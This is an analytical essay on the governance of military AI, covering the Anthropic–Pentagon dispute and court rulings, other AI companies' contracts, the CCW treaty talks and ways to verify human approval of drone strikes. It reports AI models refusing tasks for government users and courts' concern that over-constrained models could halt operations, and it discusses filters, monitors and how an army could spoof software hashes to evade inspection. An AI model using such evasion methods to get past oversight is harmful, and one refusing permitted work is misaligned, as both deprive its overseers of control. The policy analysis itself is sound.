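In the newest proposal, made on 30 November 2026, British prime minister Andy Burnham called on all nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office's announcement includes a warning that AI may soon reach a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction. Burnham said governments share responsibility for preventing this. Britain, which will hold the G20 presidency in 2027, wants the group to adopt a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

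The G20 is a promising place to try, because the United States, China and Russia all belong to it. But the compact's headings fit AI companies better than armies, because a company can disclose that its model broke into a server, while a navy that disclosed how its drones had failed would give its enemies useful information. Burnham also inherited an ambitious military programme. Britain's 2025 defence review promised more than £1 billion for a "digital targeting web", meant to connect sensors and weapons across the armed forces by 2027, the year of Britain's G20 presidency. Britain can build this and keep people in charge of it, but other governments will want to know how it does so before they accept its advice.

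António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has asked for far more definite limits on weapons. Since 2018 he has called machines that can kill without human involvement politically unacceptable and morally repugnant. In 2023 he proposed that states conclude a binding treaty by 2026. It would prohibit weapons that work without human control or oversight and cannot comply with the law of war, and it would regulate all other autonomous weapons. States have not concluded such a treaty, and his term ends on 31 December 2026.

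According to Zhong, Guterres fully endorsed the proposals on AI that Xi made in July 2026. Their agreement is about AI in general. Guterres's ban could cover a weapon that doesn't learn and can be stopped, but China's five conditions would not cover it.

In a peace message published in December 2025, Pope Leo XIV criticised political and military leaders for evading responsibility by delegating decisions about life and death to machines. He made AI the subject of his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, in May 2026. That October, he told a group of AI scientists that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must remain under human oversight.

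Burnham and Qing both fear that AI will escape people trying to control it. Leo suggests that leaders may be glad to hand over a decision because some of the blame then falls on the machine. +972's investigation of Gaza describes something similar, if its sources are right. The White House answers that commanders remain accountable, but that is not enough to remove the temptation. A commander facing an inquiry can still say that the software recommended the target, and the inquiry may well accept that excuse.

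Neither Guterres nor the pope has an army to defend or a rival to deter, so they can demand strict limits without giving anything up. That objection applies less to Leo's practical advice. He told the scientists that many of the ethical principles are already known and that the world needs institutions, especially international ones, to put them into practice.

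## How AI companies and the Pentagon disagree about the risk

Anthropic sold its Claude models to the Pentagon on terms that prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that the company drop both limits. Anthropic refused, and the government tried to cut it off from federal work. The dispute involves two questions that are easier to judge separately. One is whether current models are reliable enough to run weapons that attack without human approval. The other is whether a company or an elected government should decide how the armed forces use the models.

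### From contract terms to a blacklist

The two limits caused no trouble at first. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude with these limits in place since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that Claude also ran on classified networks as part of Palantir's Maven toolkit.

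In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every AI contract.

Two episodes added to the Pentagon's distrust. Emil Michael, its technology chief, said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a limit. An officer facing an incoming missile could not make that call. This is the Pentagon's best evidence that the limits were dangerous, though it rests on Michael's recollection. In the second episode, an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's role in the American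 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael wrote that this raised "material doubts" about whether the company would make its software stop working, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

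Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and the company's concerns "understandable", but said that no supplier would hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei (2026) replied in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the threats contradicted each other, because they treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and Claude as essential to it.

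On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Meanwhile, American forces were reportedly using Claude to find targets in Iran.

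### Why two courts reached different results

Hegseth had used two laws that different courts review, so Anthropic sued twice. The first law covers the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled on 27 August that Anthropic did not fit this definition and that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Government lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Officials were also discussing work with Anthropic on its newer model, Mythos, which they would be unlikely to do if they suspected the company of sabotage.

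The second law is broader, covering the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its use. On 25 September 2026, a D.C. Circuit panel upheld the exclusion by two to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The majority pointed out that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. Bot Mutiny quotes the majority as writing that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was aimed at deception and that Anthropic had been open about its limits.

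The definitions explain much of the difference, and the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower one. The courts do contradict each other about motive. In a passage reprinted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the majority reasoned that the Pentagon had put up with Anthropic's advocacy for years and acted only when the company refused a contract term. Lin gave more weight to Hegseth's public attack on the company's "arrogance", but Hegseth also demanded the contract term in that attack, so it supports both readings. The argument that the Pentagon retaliated is strongest for the ban on contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic, because that ban did nothing to protect a military network.

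On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse wrote that it would probably grant the request (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The designation under the broader law stays in force until the court acts.

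### Are current models reliable enough?

Amodei wrote that frontier systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He added that Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon improve them, but that the Pentagon had not accepted.

The Pentagon hardly disputed the point about reliability. It had said publicly that it did not intend to remove humans from targeting decisions, according to Fortune (2026). Michael himself warned in a memo that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation". At the appeal hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that "the model is still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported. Both judges treated these concerns as a reason to let the Pentagon exclude the model. They are at least as good a reason not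 to let any developer's model choose targets.

Reliability also depends on the task. Software simpler than a frontier model already runs ships' guns and steers drones into tanks. A frontier model is more likely to coordinate weapons, reading reports and deciding which drones go where. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic entered a Pentagon contest to develop voice control for drone swarms, with a plan that left targeting decisions to people.

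Realistic trials could answer much of this question, as long as the actual war resembled them. Developers have released much stronger models since February, so Amodei's judgement may already be outdated for some tasks. If the models pass such trials, Anthropic will need another reason to keep its limit.

### Amodei's case for arming democracies

Amodei gave another reason in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He imagined a swarm of millions or billions of armed drones, directed by powerful AI, that no army could beat and that a government could also use against its own citizens. His main fear was that there would be too few "fingers on the button", so a small group could use AI to stage a coup. More reliable drones would not remove that danger. He suggested that branches of government other than the executive might need to share in the oversight.

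On this view, the two contract limits address parts of the same risk. Mass surveillance would let a government find its opponents, and an autonomous force would let it suppress them without relying on soldiers who might refuse.

Yet Amodei accepts much of the deterrence argument. In his February statement, he calls partially autonomous weapons "vital to the defense of democracy" and concedes that fully autonomous ones "may prove critical for our national defense". He wrote that Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. In a 2024 essay, he wanted a coalition of democracies to use its lead in AI to gain military superiority. He shares the Pentagon's premises that rivals will build these weapons and that a weaker democracy invites attack. He and the Pentagon disagree about whether to remove human approval now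 and who should check the people in command.

Amodei's position is hard to maintain because he wants democracies to lead in a technology that he thinks could destroy them from within, and every Chinese advance will be an argument for cutting the safeguards short. He can answer that a democracy conquered by an autocracy also loses its freedom. That is true, but a government would still have to decide how long it can safely wait for safeguards.

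### Karp, Luckey and the cost of refusing

Alex Karp, who runs Palantir, thinks waiting to build AI weapons is more dangerous than building them. In a 2023 New York Times essay, he wrote that America's adversaries would not pause for "theatrical debates" about military technology. Karp also took the risk of losing control seriously, calling for urgent work on guardrails that would limit how AI programs connect themselves to power grids and defence networks. But he wanted engineers to build the weapons anyway, arguing that refusing would let rivals decide what those weapons are like.

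Palmer Luckey, the founder of the drone maker Anduril, also makes a moral argument, often asking what moral high ground there is in a land mine that cannot tell a school bus from a Russian tank. This is a fair reply to people who object to any intelligence in a weapon, but Anthropic's limit still allowed a drone that can tell the two apart and needs a person's approval before it attacks. Luckey's comparison works better where jamming makes it impossible to get that approval.

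Both companies say that people stay responsible. Trae Stephens, another Anduril founder, said in 2024 that he wanted an "accountable, responsible party in the loop" for every decision that could involve killing. Luckey has said that Anduril's weapons have a kill switch, but a kill switch that works by radio fails when an enemy jams the link. The companies' position resembles the American government's position on human judgment, and under both, a person can be accountable for a weapon without being in control of it.

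In 2025 the US Army signed an agreement with Palantir worth up to $10 billion over ten years, and in 2026 it signed one with Anduril worth up to $20 billion. Both companies benefit if the threat looks urgent and the rules are loose. Anthropic has commercial interests too, because it markets itself on safety and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A company's opinion of how soon its product will be safe or necessary is therefore weak evidence by itself, though these interests don't show that anyone is insincere.

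### Should a company or the government decide?

Trump wrote that the decision about how the military fights "belongs to YOUR COMMANDER-IN-CHIEF". The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to his administration, argued more carefully in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that officials accountable to the president and the public must decide how to conduct a war, and that a supplier who can withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even without intending sabotage. This is persuasive for decisions during an operation, since voters can remove a president but not Amodei. Amodei himself wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions".

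A limit a company states before signing a contract is different from a veto in battle. A buyer who dislikes the limit can choose another supplier, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch. Lin noted that nobody disputes the Pentagon's right to make that choice.

The "all lawful uses" clause also gives elected legislators less say than it seems to. Congress has passed no general ban on autonomous weapons. The main rules are in the Pentagon's own directive, which the executive branch can rewrite, so in practice the clause lets the Pentagon set most of its own limits. Congress could settle the matter by passing limits that would bind the Pentagon and every supplier, but it had made little progress by April, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

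### What OpenAI and Google agreed

OpenAI announced its own agreement on 28 February, the day after the government blacklisted Anthropic. Google followed in April, although more than 580 employees had urged its chief executive to refuse, as The Next Web reported. The terms compare as follows:

| | Anthropic's earlier terms | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Permitted use** | National security work, with listed exceptions | All lawful purposes | Any lawful government purpose |
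| **Autonomous weapons** | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent control of them where law or policy requires human control | Not without "appropriate human oversight and control" |
| **Safety filters** | A monitor whose results Anthropic cannot see | OpenAI runs and updates them | Google adjusts them at the government's request |
| **If the Pentagon breaks the terms** | Legal action | OpenAI can end the contract | No right to veto lawful decisions |

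OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) claims that the company's deal has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. That is doubtful for the weapons clause, which applies only where another rule already requires human control. Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each attack, so if senior officials approved a fully autonomous weapon under the directive, the clause would seem to allow it.

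OpenAI also says that the contract holds the Pentagon to the laws and policies of early 2026, even if they change later. But in the wording it has published, only the sentence about testing cites a dated version of the directive. The White House has ordered the directive rewritten, so lawyers could argue about which version governs the rest.

The technical limits are more substantial. OpenAI's models run only in data centres, with filters the company controls and security-cleared engineers on hand. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. That is true of a drone that has lost its radio link, but a model in a data centre could still assign targets to a hundred drones before takeoff, or direct them while the link held.

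Google kept less control, with a contract that gives it no right "to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", according to Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, called the contract's limits "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", Axios reported. Google did pull out of the Pentagon's drone swarm contest after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware. It was apparently willing to sell general access to its model but not to build a particular weapon. That refusal does little to limit how the Pentagon uses the model.

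### What a clause can enforce on a classified network

Anthropic's limits existed only in its contract. Once Claude is running on a classified system, the company cannot read the military's requests, change the model or shut it down. If an officer used Claude to run an autonomous weapon, Anthropic would probably learn of it only from a contractor or a leak. It could then sue, but the operation would be long over and much of the evidence would be secret.

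A filter can act faster, but it may not have enough information. Suppose someone asks a model to rank 40 vehicles by how likely they are to be missile launchers. The request looks the same whether an officer will study the answer or a program will send it straight to a drone. To tell the difference, the company must know what the model is connected to. OpenAI's engineers with security clearances might find out if the Pentagon lets them see the whole system.

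A developer can also train the model itself to refuse. This is the only kind of company limit that might stop a government willing to break the law, since terms of service would not deter a president who sent drones against Congress. Anthropic cannot switch the model off remotely, but it decides how to train the new versions the Pentagon needs. According to Defense News, the D.C. Circuit majority feared that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail. That fear is reasonable, since some refusals would be mistaken.

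OpenAI has more day-to-day control over its models than Anthropic had, because it runs and updates the filters. On the majority's reading of the law, that control could make OpenAI a supply-chain risk too. The Pentagon has not treated it as one, presumably because OpenAI accepted the use of its models for "all lawful purposes". Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would face a choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated ...". In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the industry group CCIA also objects to the uncertainty for contractors.

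Some checks would not put an operation at risk. The Pentagon could keep a complete record of requests and of the systems that received the answers, and let cleared inspectors from outside the chain of command read it afterwards. The Pentagon already tests each new version of Claude before using it, so it could look for unwanted refusals at the same time. Inspectors would find a forbidden use only after it had happened, but perhaps in time to prevent more.

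A single company's refusal does little to restrain a military that can buy elsewhere. When Google left the Pentagon's Project Maven in 2018 after its employees protested, Palantir took over the work. The eight companies that signed classified-network agreements in May 2026 accepted "lawful operational use", according to the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to offer OpenAI's terms to every AI company, which might have set a common minimum, but Google accepted looser terms two months later.

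## International negotiations and the problem of verification

If one government limits its autonomous weapons, others may still build them, much as another AI company may accept a Pentagon contract that one refuses. A treaty could bind several governments at once. Diplomats have discussed one in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose five protocols restrict weapons such as mines, incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. In November 2026 they agreed to draft "an instrument" by 2028, but they did not agree on whether it would be binding. Even a binding instrument would leave open how one country could check that another's drones wait for human approval.

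### From informal meetings to a draft

The talks began as informal meetings, and in 2016 the CCW's members set up the Group of Governmental Experts. By 2021 the group's members had proposed everything from a binding treaty to no new measures, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* records the group's conclusions that states should limit a weapon's targets, duration and area of operation, and should not deploy one that cannot comply with international law. The conclusion about deployment changed little, because using such a weapon was already illegal.

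Progress was slow partly because the CCW works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. Each protocol binds only the states that accept it, so a member that dislikes one could let it pass and decline to join. Opponents presumably block protocols anyway because allies, courts and suppliers of parts may come to treat the rules as normal, which can put pressure on states that stay out.

In late 2023 the members told the group to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The last phrase let supporters and opponents of a treaty work on the same text. Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador, chaired 30 days of formal meetings over three years and revised a "rolling text" as the talks went on.

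### What the draft would have prohibited and restricted

The December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) prohibited some autonomous weapons and restricted the rest, an approach that many states favour. It prohibited weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or cannot be used lawfully for some other reason. It also prohibited using an autonomous weapon if its effects could not be "anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires. Most of this repeats existing law. The rule on effects is the most useful part because it is directly relevant to weapons that search a large area for a long time.

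For all other autonomous weapons, the draft said states should:

- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a weapon can make by itself;
- prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention;
- make sure people can deactivate it in time, or that it destroys or disables itself;
- keep it within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects;
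- have a person assess the legal obligations, with due regard for ethics.

These measures allow more than they appear to. A loitering munition that nobody can recall could search a hundred square kilometres for two hours and still satisfy the third measure, provided it then destroyed itself. The draft also used "should" for these measures, while it stated the prohibitions without qualification.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, wanted two stricter rules. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, because the ICRC could hardly imagine a realistic battle in which they would not seriously endanger civilians or wounded and surrendering soldiers. The Ukrainian test near Bakhmut, if the manufacturer's account is right, would have broken this rule even though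 no civilians were in the field. The second rule would allow attacks only on objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A civilian bus is a lawful target while it carries troops, but it may be carrying commuters by the time a weapon finds it. Earlier drafts contained such a restriction, but it was gone by July 2026.

### The definition adopted in September 2026

The expert group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. Its definition, which resembles the American one, covers weapons and other equipment "operating together" that can find, choose and fatally attack a target without a human operator stepping in. Earlier drafts had required the components to be "functionally integrated".

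Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the new wording may cover far more equipment than the old. In a modern network, one sensor may spot a target, a distant computer may confirm it and the closest drone may attack. Any of these parts could then belong to an autonomous weapon for a few minutes, and governments might have to put all of them through the legal reviews required for new weapons. In den Bosch told delegates that the old and new phrases meant the same thing. Sari's reading is closer to the text, and governments that dislike the result will probably reopen the question in the next talks.

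According to the United Nations transcript of that afternoon, In den Bosch also put two interpretations on record before the group adopted the report. The first was that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. The second was that the definition excludes a weapon if personnel have chosen a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation, but not if they have named only a class of targets and left the weapon to find them. The Pentagon's directive draws nearly the same line, so the group's definition has the same problem when a tank formation scatters before the drones arrive.

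### How the wording on human control changed

The United States objected to the term "human control" throughout the negotiations. In 2025 its delegates said that the law of war does not require human control and that states understand the term in different ways (Reaching Critical Will, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*). In March 2026 they proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead (Varella, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). Many delegations rejected this as too weak. An officer can act carefully and in good faith and still have no means of stopping the weapon.

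The group settled on "control and human judgment", where "human" comes after "control" and so describes only the judgment. France nevertheless reads the report as confirming that humans exercise control, while the United States can read it as containing no such statement.

Larger changes came on the last day. Tan (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a dispatch for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, relays a Washington Post investigation based on documents and three people with knowledge of the talks. In a closed session, with the UN's cameras off and outside observers gone, American and Russian diplomats rewrote much of the text. Each country had brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the edits. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) adds that the two countries forced out a requirement for people to review targets that AI had selected. The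 main changes were these:

| Subject | Earlier drafts | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment", exercised directly or indirectly |
| Reliability | Weapons must work predictably and reliably | Deleted |
| Targets selected by AI | A person reviews them before the attack | Deleted |
| Ethics | States give it due regard | Deleted |
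| Changes the weapon makes to its own mission | None that are significant without a person | Left for later talks |

The investigation relies partly on anonymous sources, but statements diplomats made a week later support it. Austria complained of "important paragraphs deleted" at the last minute by a few delegations, which it did not name. Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on human control.

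According to the Post, several of the deleted provisions resembled rules in the Pentagon's own directive, so the United States probably did not consider such rules unworkable. It may have wanted to avoid an international commitment to them, or to keep its options open while the Pentagon rewrote the directive.

Most treaty supporters accepted the weakened report anyway. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) calls it a sufficient foundation for negotiations. Accepting it was reasonable, because without consensus the November conference would have had no agreed text.

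### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's members hold a review conference about every five years, and the seventh opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028. That morning, The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the United States and Russia were expected to resist. Russia held up the agenda throughout the first day in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026).

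A clear majority supported the proposal, and a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. The size of the majority depends on how support is defined. In August, the campaign Stop Killer Robots had listed more than 70 states that were ready to negotiate from the expert group's text. Of these, 66 were among the CCW's 128 members, just over half. Jurist, a legal news service, reported that during the conference the campaign counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Being open to negotiation is a much weaker commitment than supporting a treaty, so 98 is an upper limit on the number of states that supported one.

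The most detailed account of what happened next is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) by Magnus Løvold, who writes for a group that campaigns for a treaty. By Thursday evening, he reports, every operative part of the proposal was in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. Some delegations wanted to replace "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and "protocol" with "instrument or instruments". That same day, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and reportedly agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions.

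On Friday afternoon a compromise appeared that called for a "framework protocol", though nobody seemed sure what that was. Russia's chief delegate reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. During the night the treaty's supporters gave up the word "protocol" too and offered an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements. In the text at about two in the morning, states would "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia still objected. By half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

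The expert group now has 2027 and 2028 to elaborate the instrument. It will then recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, and adopting a protocol will again need consensus. The open question of whether the instrument will be binding matters more than the change of verb, because diplomats can draft a treaty under either verb, but Russia or the United States can still block its adoption.

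ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, who called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass might be half empty. The outcome is a small advance on the group's previous mandate, which allowed it to prepare only elements of an instrument. Campaigners are right that it does not commit anyone to a rule. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided over the talks, replied that the requirement for consensus had made a treaty mandate impossible.

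### Why states disagree about a treaty

The two sides disagree mainly about whether existing law is enough. At a preparatory meeting in September, Russia repeated that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and that each state should choose its own form of human control, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. Treaty supporters answer that the law of war places duties on people and states, not on machines, which they say leaves a gap when a machine selects the target and nobody intended the result. In den Bosch summarised this argument for Reuters in a report carried by ThePrint.

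The United States made a more technical case. Its delegate said that the group needed several more years to work out how existing rules apply and when states should review a modified weapon, and proposed specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. Some of this is sensible, because a rule gives little protection if soldiers interpret it differently. But the December draft already had a provision on reviewing modified weapons, which was dropped in September, so lack of time cannot be the whole explanation. At the November conference, the United States favoured voluntary norms over treaty prohibitions.

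Austria warned that without common rules, each country will develop its own reading of the law, and said that another round of discussion would settle nothing. Pakistan had argued in March that delegates should ask whether a safeguard meets today's dangers, not whether its wording already appears in the law of war. This is a good reply to the American objection to "human control", since a new treaty is meant to add to existing law.

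Other governments fall in between. Türkiye accepted the September report but opposes any binding instrument, and stated for the record that nothing in the report requires it to share source code or training data. India wants more talks but does not want to stigmatise the technology or impede research, and told delegates that countries face different threats. China said only that it wanted a mutually acceptable mandate. Switzerland wants a binding instrument but would accept one that mixes binding and political commitments, much like the compromise that failed in November.

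Russia and the United States did not mention verification in their September statements, so their objections would apply even to a treaty that inspectors could verify perfectly.

### Votes, declarations and summits

In the UN General Assembly, where states decide by vote, no single government can block a resolution. The Assembly has repeatedly called for action on autonomous weapons:

| General Assembly vote | For | Against | Abstained | United States | Russia |
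|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | For | Against |
| December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | For | Against |
| December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Against | Against |

The 2024 resolution led to two days of consultations in New York in May 2025, open to countries outside the CCW. The 2025 resolution urged the CCW's members to complete their elements with a view to future negotiations. The resolutions are not binding, so states give up little by voting for them. More than twice as many states voted for the 2025 resolution as had said they were ready to negotiate from the expert group's text. The votes are better evidence of a change in the American position than of willingness to negotiate, since the United States went from supporting the resolutions to opposing them within a year.

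In February 2023, the United States had launched its own alternative, a set of voluntary commitments called the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Signatories promise to give military AI well-defined uses, test it, have senior officials oversee the most consequential applications and be able to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. By the end of 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, but Russia and China had not. The first version also included a promise to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions, but the United States removed it before states endorsed the declaration.

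The declaration covers weapons as well as logistics and intelligence software, which the CCW talks mostly leave out. Its weakness is that each signatory judges its own compliance. For example, a navy could promise to test its patrol boats thoroughly and never disclose the results.

The summits on military AI that the Netherlands and South Korea started have lost support. In The Hague in February 2023, about 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call to action. In Seoul in September 2024, about 60 endorsed a more specific "blueprint", but China did not. In February 2026, 85 countries attended the summit in A Coruña, Spain, and only 35 signed its declaration. The texts had become more specific, so some of the decline may reflect their contents rather than a loss of interest. But the 2026 declaration was still modest, and the United States and China, two countries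 that need to restrain each other, both refused to sign it.

### A treaty made outside the CCW

After the November conference, Løvold concluded that states serious about a treaty would have to pursue it elsewhere. A group of willing governments could call its own conference, as governments did for land mines and cluster munitions, or the General Assembly could open negotiations and adopt a text by vote. Panama has also suggested exploring Article 8 of the CCW itself, which lets a majority of members convene a conference on a new protocol. Opponents would attend, though, and surely insist on consensus there too.

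If no state had a veto, the negotiators could restore everything cut from the drafts and add the ICRC's proposed ban on weapons that target people. They could also forbid companies in member states to supply parts for prohibited weapons, which might matter because drones use cameras, chips and motors from many countries.

The United States, Russia and Israel would almost certainly stay out of a treaty negotiated outside the CCW, and China probably would too. In that case, the treaty would not bind the forces facing each other across the Taiwan Strait. In the war between Russia and Ukraine, it would bind only Ukraine or neither side. Some supporters of binding rules also want to keep the talks in Geneva. South Africa called for a negotiating mandate in September but warned against moving to another forum, and Japan, South Korea, India and Britain also defended the CCW.

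States that want a strong treaty can benefit from the option of negotiating outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), even if they never use it. Russia called talks elsewhere "counterproductive", and the United States asked states to put the CCW first. If both would dislike a strong treaty that they had no part in writing, its supporters have some leverage before 2028, provided that their threat to leave is credible. A coalition that includes South Africa may find it hard to make a credible threat.

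### Why human approval is hard to verify

A small attack drone might have a camera, a radio and a computer that recognises vehicles. When it finds a tank, it sends a picture to a soldier and waits for the soldier to press a button before it attacks. An engineer could make the drone autonomous by changing the instruction to wait, which might mean editing a single line of software, and could send the update to a thousand drones overnight. Their shape, range and warhead would stay the same. A satellite could not detect the change. An inspector who watched the drone fly could not detect it either, because the owner would show it in supervised mode.

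If autonomous weapons were defined by capability, an inspector would not have to prove which mode a drone had used. A drone whose software contained a mode for attacking without human approval would count even when that mode was switched off. But the definition would also cover a great many ordinary weapons, and the owner could remove the mode before an inspection and reinstall it afterwards.

The December draft did not try to solve the verification problem. It asked each state to investigate its own incidents and encouraged states to voluntarily share how they conduct legal reviews, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. None of the CCW's existing protocols provides for inspections either. To verify compliance, a treaty would need some combination of checks on software, records, hardware and attacks.

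### Inspecting the code

Inspectors could read a drone's source code and confirm that it waits for human approval before attacking. To check that the drones in the warehouse run the same software, they could compare hashes. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. If the hash of the software on a drone matches the hash of the software they read, the two are the same.

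Inspectors could test a random sample of drones instead of every one. Suppose an army has 10,000 drones, of which 500 run forbidden software. A random sample of 60 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of the 500. But if only 50 drones run it, a sample of that size will miss all of them about three times in four, and inspectors would need to test about 600 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding one.

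The results hold only for the day of the inspection. The army could install different software the next morning, so inspections would have to be frequent and unannounced. The army could also program a drone to report the hash of the approved software while running something else, so inspectors would have to take out its memory and read it directly. Even if the army cooperated fully, inspectors could not tell from reading the software how it would behave in every situation, because the part that recognises targets is a trained network of millions of numbers.

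The weapon's owner would object that the code also shows how to defeat it. An enemy who knows what the software looks for can build a better decoy, and one who knows how the radio changes frequencies can jam it. Engineers could reduce this risk by putting the approval step on a separate chip that keeps the warhead from arming until it receives a coded message. Inspectors would examine only that chip and its wiring, and the rest could stay secret. But they would have to be sure that no other circuit could set off the warhead. They would also learn only that the weapon needs a coded message, not whether a soldier or a computer sends it.

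### Tamper-proof logs of human approval

A log could show what happened in actual attacks. Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a version of this in 2013, in which the control station would record the time, the operator, the screen image and the moment of approval for every attack. The army would keep these records secret but send their hashes to an international body, which could learn nothing about the attacks from the hashes. If a strike were later questioned, the army would have to produce the matching record. Investigators could detect a replacement because its hash would not match the one the army had sent.

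Logs could show whether a human approved a strike, and whether that approval was only nominal. An operator who approved 180 strikes in an hour spent an average of 20 seconds at most on each. One Israeli officer reportedly spent that long on each target that Lavender marked. Inspecting a weapon could not reveal such quick approvals, but even a log cannot show whether the operator understood the situation.

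Checking records puts fewer secrets at risk than checking code. The number of hashes might reveal how many attacks an army makes each day, but the army could hide this by adding dummy records. Opening a record is riskier because the picture in it may show what a sensor can see and how the army found the target. If the army hashes every record separately, it can open one without exposing the others.

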